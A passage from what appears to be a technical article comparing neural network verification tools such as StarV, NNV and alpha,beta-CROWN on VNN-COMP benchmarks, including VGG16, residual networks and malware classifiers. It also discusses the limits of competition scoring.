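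Running α,β-CROWN with its competition settings on the original network and StarV's four sets would show how much each cause contributes. Entering StarV in the competition would also help, since it took part in neither 2023 nor 2026. With a limit of 20 minutes per instance, StarV's faster sparse format would have finished the sets with 200 and 400 varying pixels, but not those with 1,000 and 3,000.

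Until then, the claim that only StarV can handle this problem is too strong. Two teams outside the star-set and CROWN groups also proved VGG16 instances. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, proved 13 in 2023 without a graphics card, mainly using simpler sets such as zonotopes. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, proved 15 in 2026.

Tran and colleagues' test still shows that StarV can finish those four sets in reasonable time without a specialist tuning it for a competition. In the same test, nnenum finished two of the sets. Marabou timed out on all four and also did poorly in the 2023 competition, where it solved only three VGG16 instances.

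### Residual networks and smaller classifiers

VGG16 is the hardest case for ImageStars because of its size. NNV has done much better on smaller convolutional networks. Each cell below gives the number of properties proved plus the number of violations found in 2026:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NNV | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | convolutional | 62 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 | 45 + 17 |
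| Metaroom | convolutional | 100 | 93 + 6 | 92 + 4 | 50 + 2 |
| MalBeWare | convolutional | 150 | 121 + 29 | 119 + 17 | 79 + 8, and 2 wrong |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 200 | 127 + 33 | 93 + 12 | not entered |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 200 | 139 + 38 | 80 + 10 | not entered |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | residual, with max pooling | 39 | 11 + 28 | 11 + 28 | not entered |

NNV's results on Collins RUL, a benchmark of networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, show how much the program has improved. In 2023 NNV proved 23 instances and received 27 penalties, which reduced its score to zero. The other leading tools found 27 violations that year, so NNV probably found the same ones but failed to supply valid counterexamples, which the organisers also penalise. In 2026 NNV solved all 62 instances without a penalty.

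On MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 instances using only a gradient-based attack and then CROWN-style bounds, without splitting. Results on such an easy benchmark are weak evidence of which advanced method is more precise. nnenum's low count there is more likely due to the program itself than to the limits of star sets.

Part of NNV's deficit comes from how it searches for violations, not from how precisely it computes sets. NNV only samples inputs, while n2v also runs an attack that follows the network's gradient. On CIFAR-100, NNV found 12 violations, n2v found 32, and α,β-CROWN found 33. On TinyImageNet, NNV found 10 and n2v found 35. A better attack would therefore recover most of the missing violations without any change to the ImageStars.

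NNV also trails on proofs, by 34 on CIFAR-100 and 59 on TinyImageNet. Some of the results counted as its proofs may be only probabilistic, because its entry includes a probabilistic mode whose verdicts the competition scores in the same way as proofs.

The running times suggest that NNV used its probabilistic mode on TinyImageNet. Nearly all its proofs there took between 29 and 39 seconds, while α,β-CROWN's times ranged from under one second to over a minute. A star-set analysis should take longer when more neurons are undecided, but the probabilistic mode should not. If NNV did use that mode, those 80 verdicts are well-supported estimates, not ImageStar proofs. They are probably correct, since NNV received no penalties in 2026.

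The choice of instances also affects the comparison. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple then proved none of the remaining 400 instances, roughly as expected after that filtering. The filter makes the benchmarks harder, but it also means the results don't show how often a simple method would be enough for an ordinary user.

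NNV matched the winner on only one benchmark with max pooling, CCTSDB-YOLO. Only two input values vary in that benchmark, so case splits can cut the set into relatively few pieces. This result doesn't suggest that NNV could handle thousands of varying pixels.

VGG16 is the only max pooling benchmark in the 2026 competition that tests proofs over many varying pixels. Another benchmark uses traffic sign networks with weights limited to +1 and −1. No tool proved any of its 45 instances, although α,β-CROWN found 36 violations. A third, from Collins Aerospace, has six instances, all violated, and NNV found two of the violations.

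### What the points don't measure

The competition requires one verdict per instance. This suits bounding methods such as CROWN, which don't have to describe all the outputs the network can produce. Given the results above, α,β-CROWN is the obvious first choice for someone who needs only a yes or no.

An engineer can reuse a reachable set to check other properties. For example, after proving that a network always ranks "corn" first, the engineer may want to know whether "ear" always ranks second. With an output ImageStar, this takes a few hundred more LPs over the set already computed. A bounding method would have to compute new bounds for the new margins, although it could reuse its ranges for the intermediate layers.

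An exact analysis can also return every counterexample in the input set, while the competition requires only one. The full set could help someone retrain the network or measure the unsafe region. The organisers give no points for it and couldn't easily do so, because most of the competing tools don't produce such a set. The exact method also can't provide it for networks too large for the analysis to finish.

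Total scores also don't show which instances each tool solves. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. A user with enough computing time could gain by running two very different tools.

Vibecheck takes this idea further by combining star sets with zonotopes, CROWN-style bounds and branch and bound on a graphics card in one program. Bak's group developed it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came second in 2026 with no penalties. It proved 16 of the 18 VGG16 instances, but Ladner and colleagues don't report which of its methods proved them, so these proofs can't be counted as a success for star sets.
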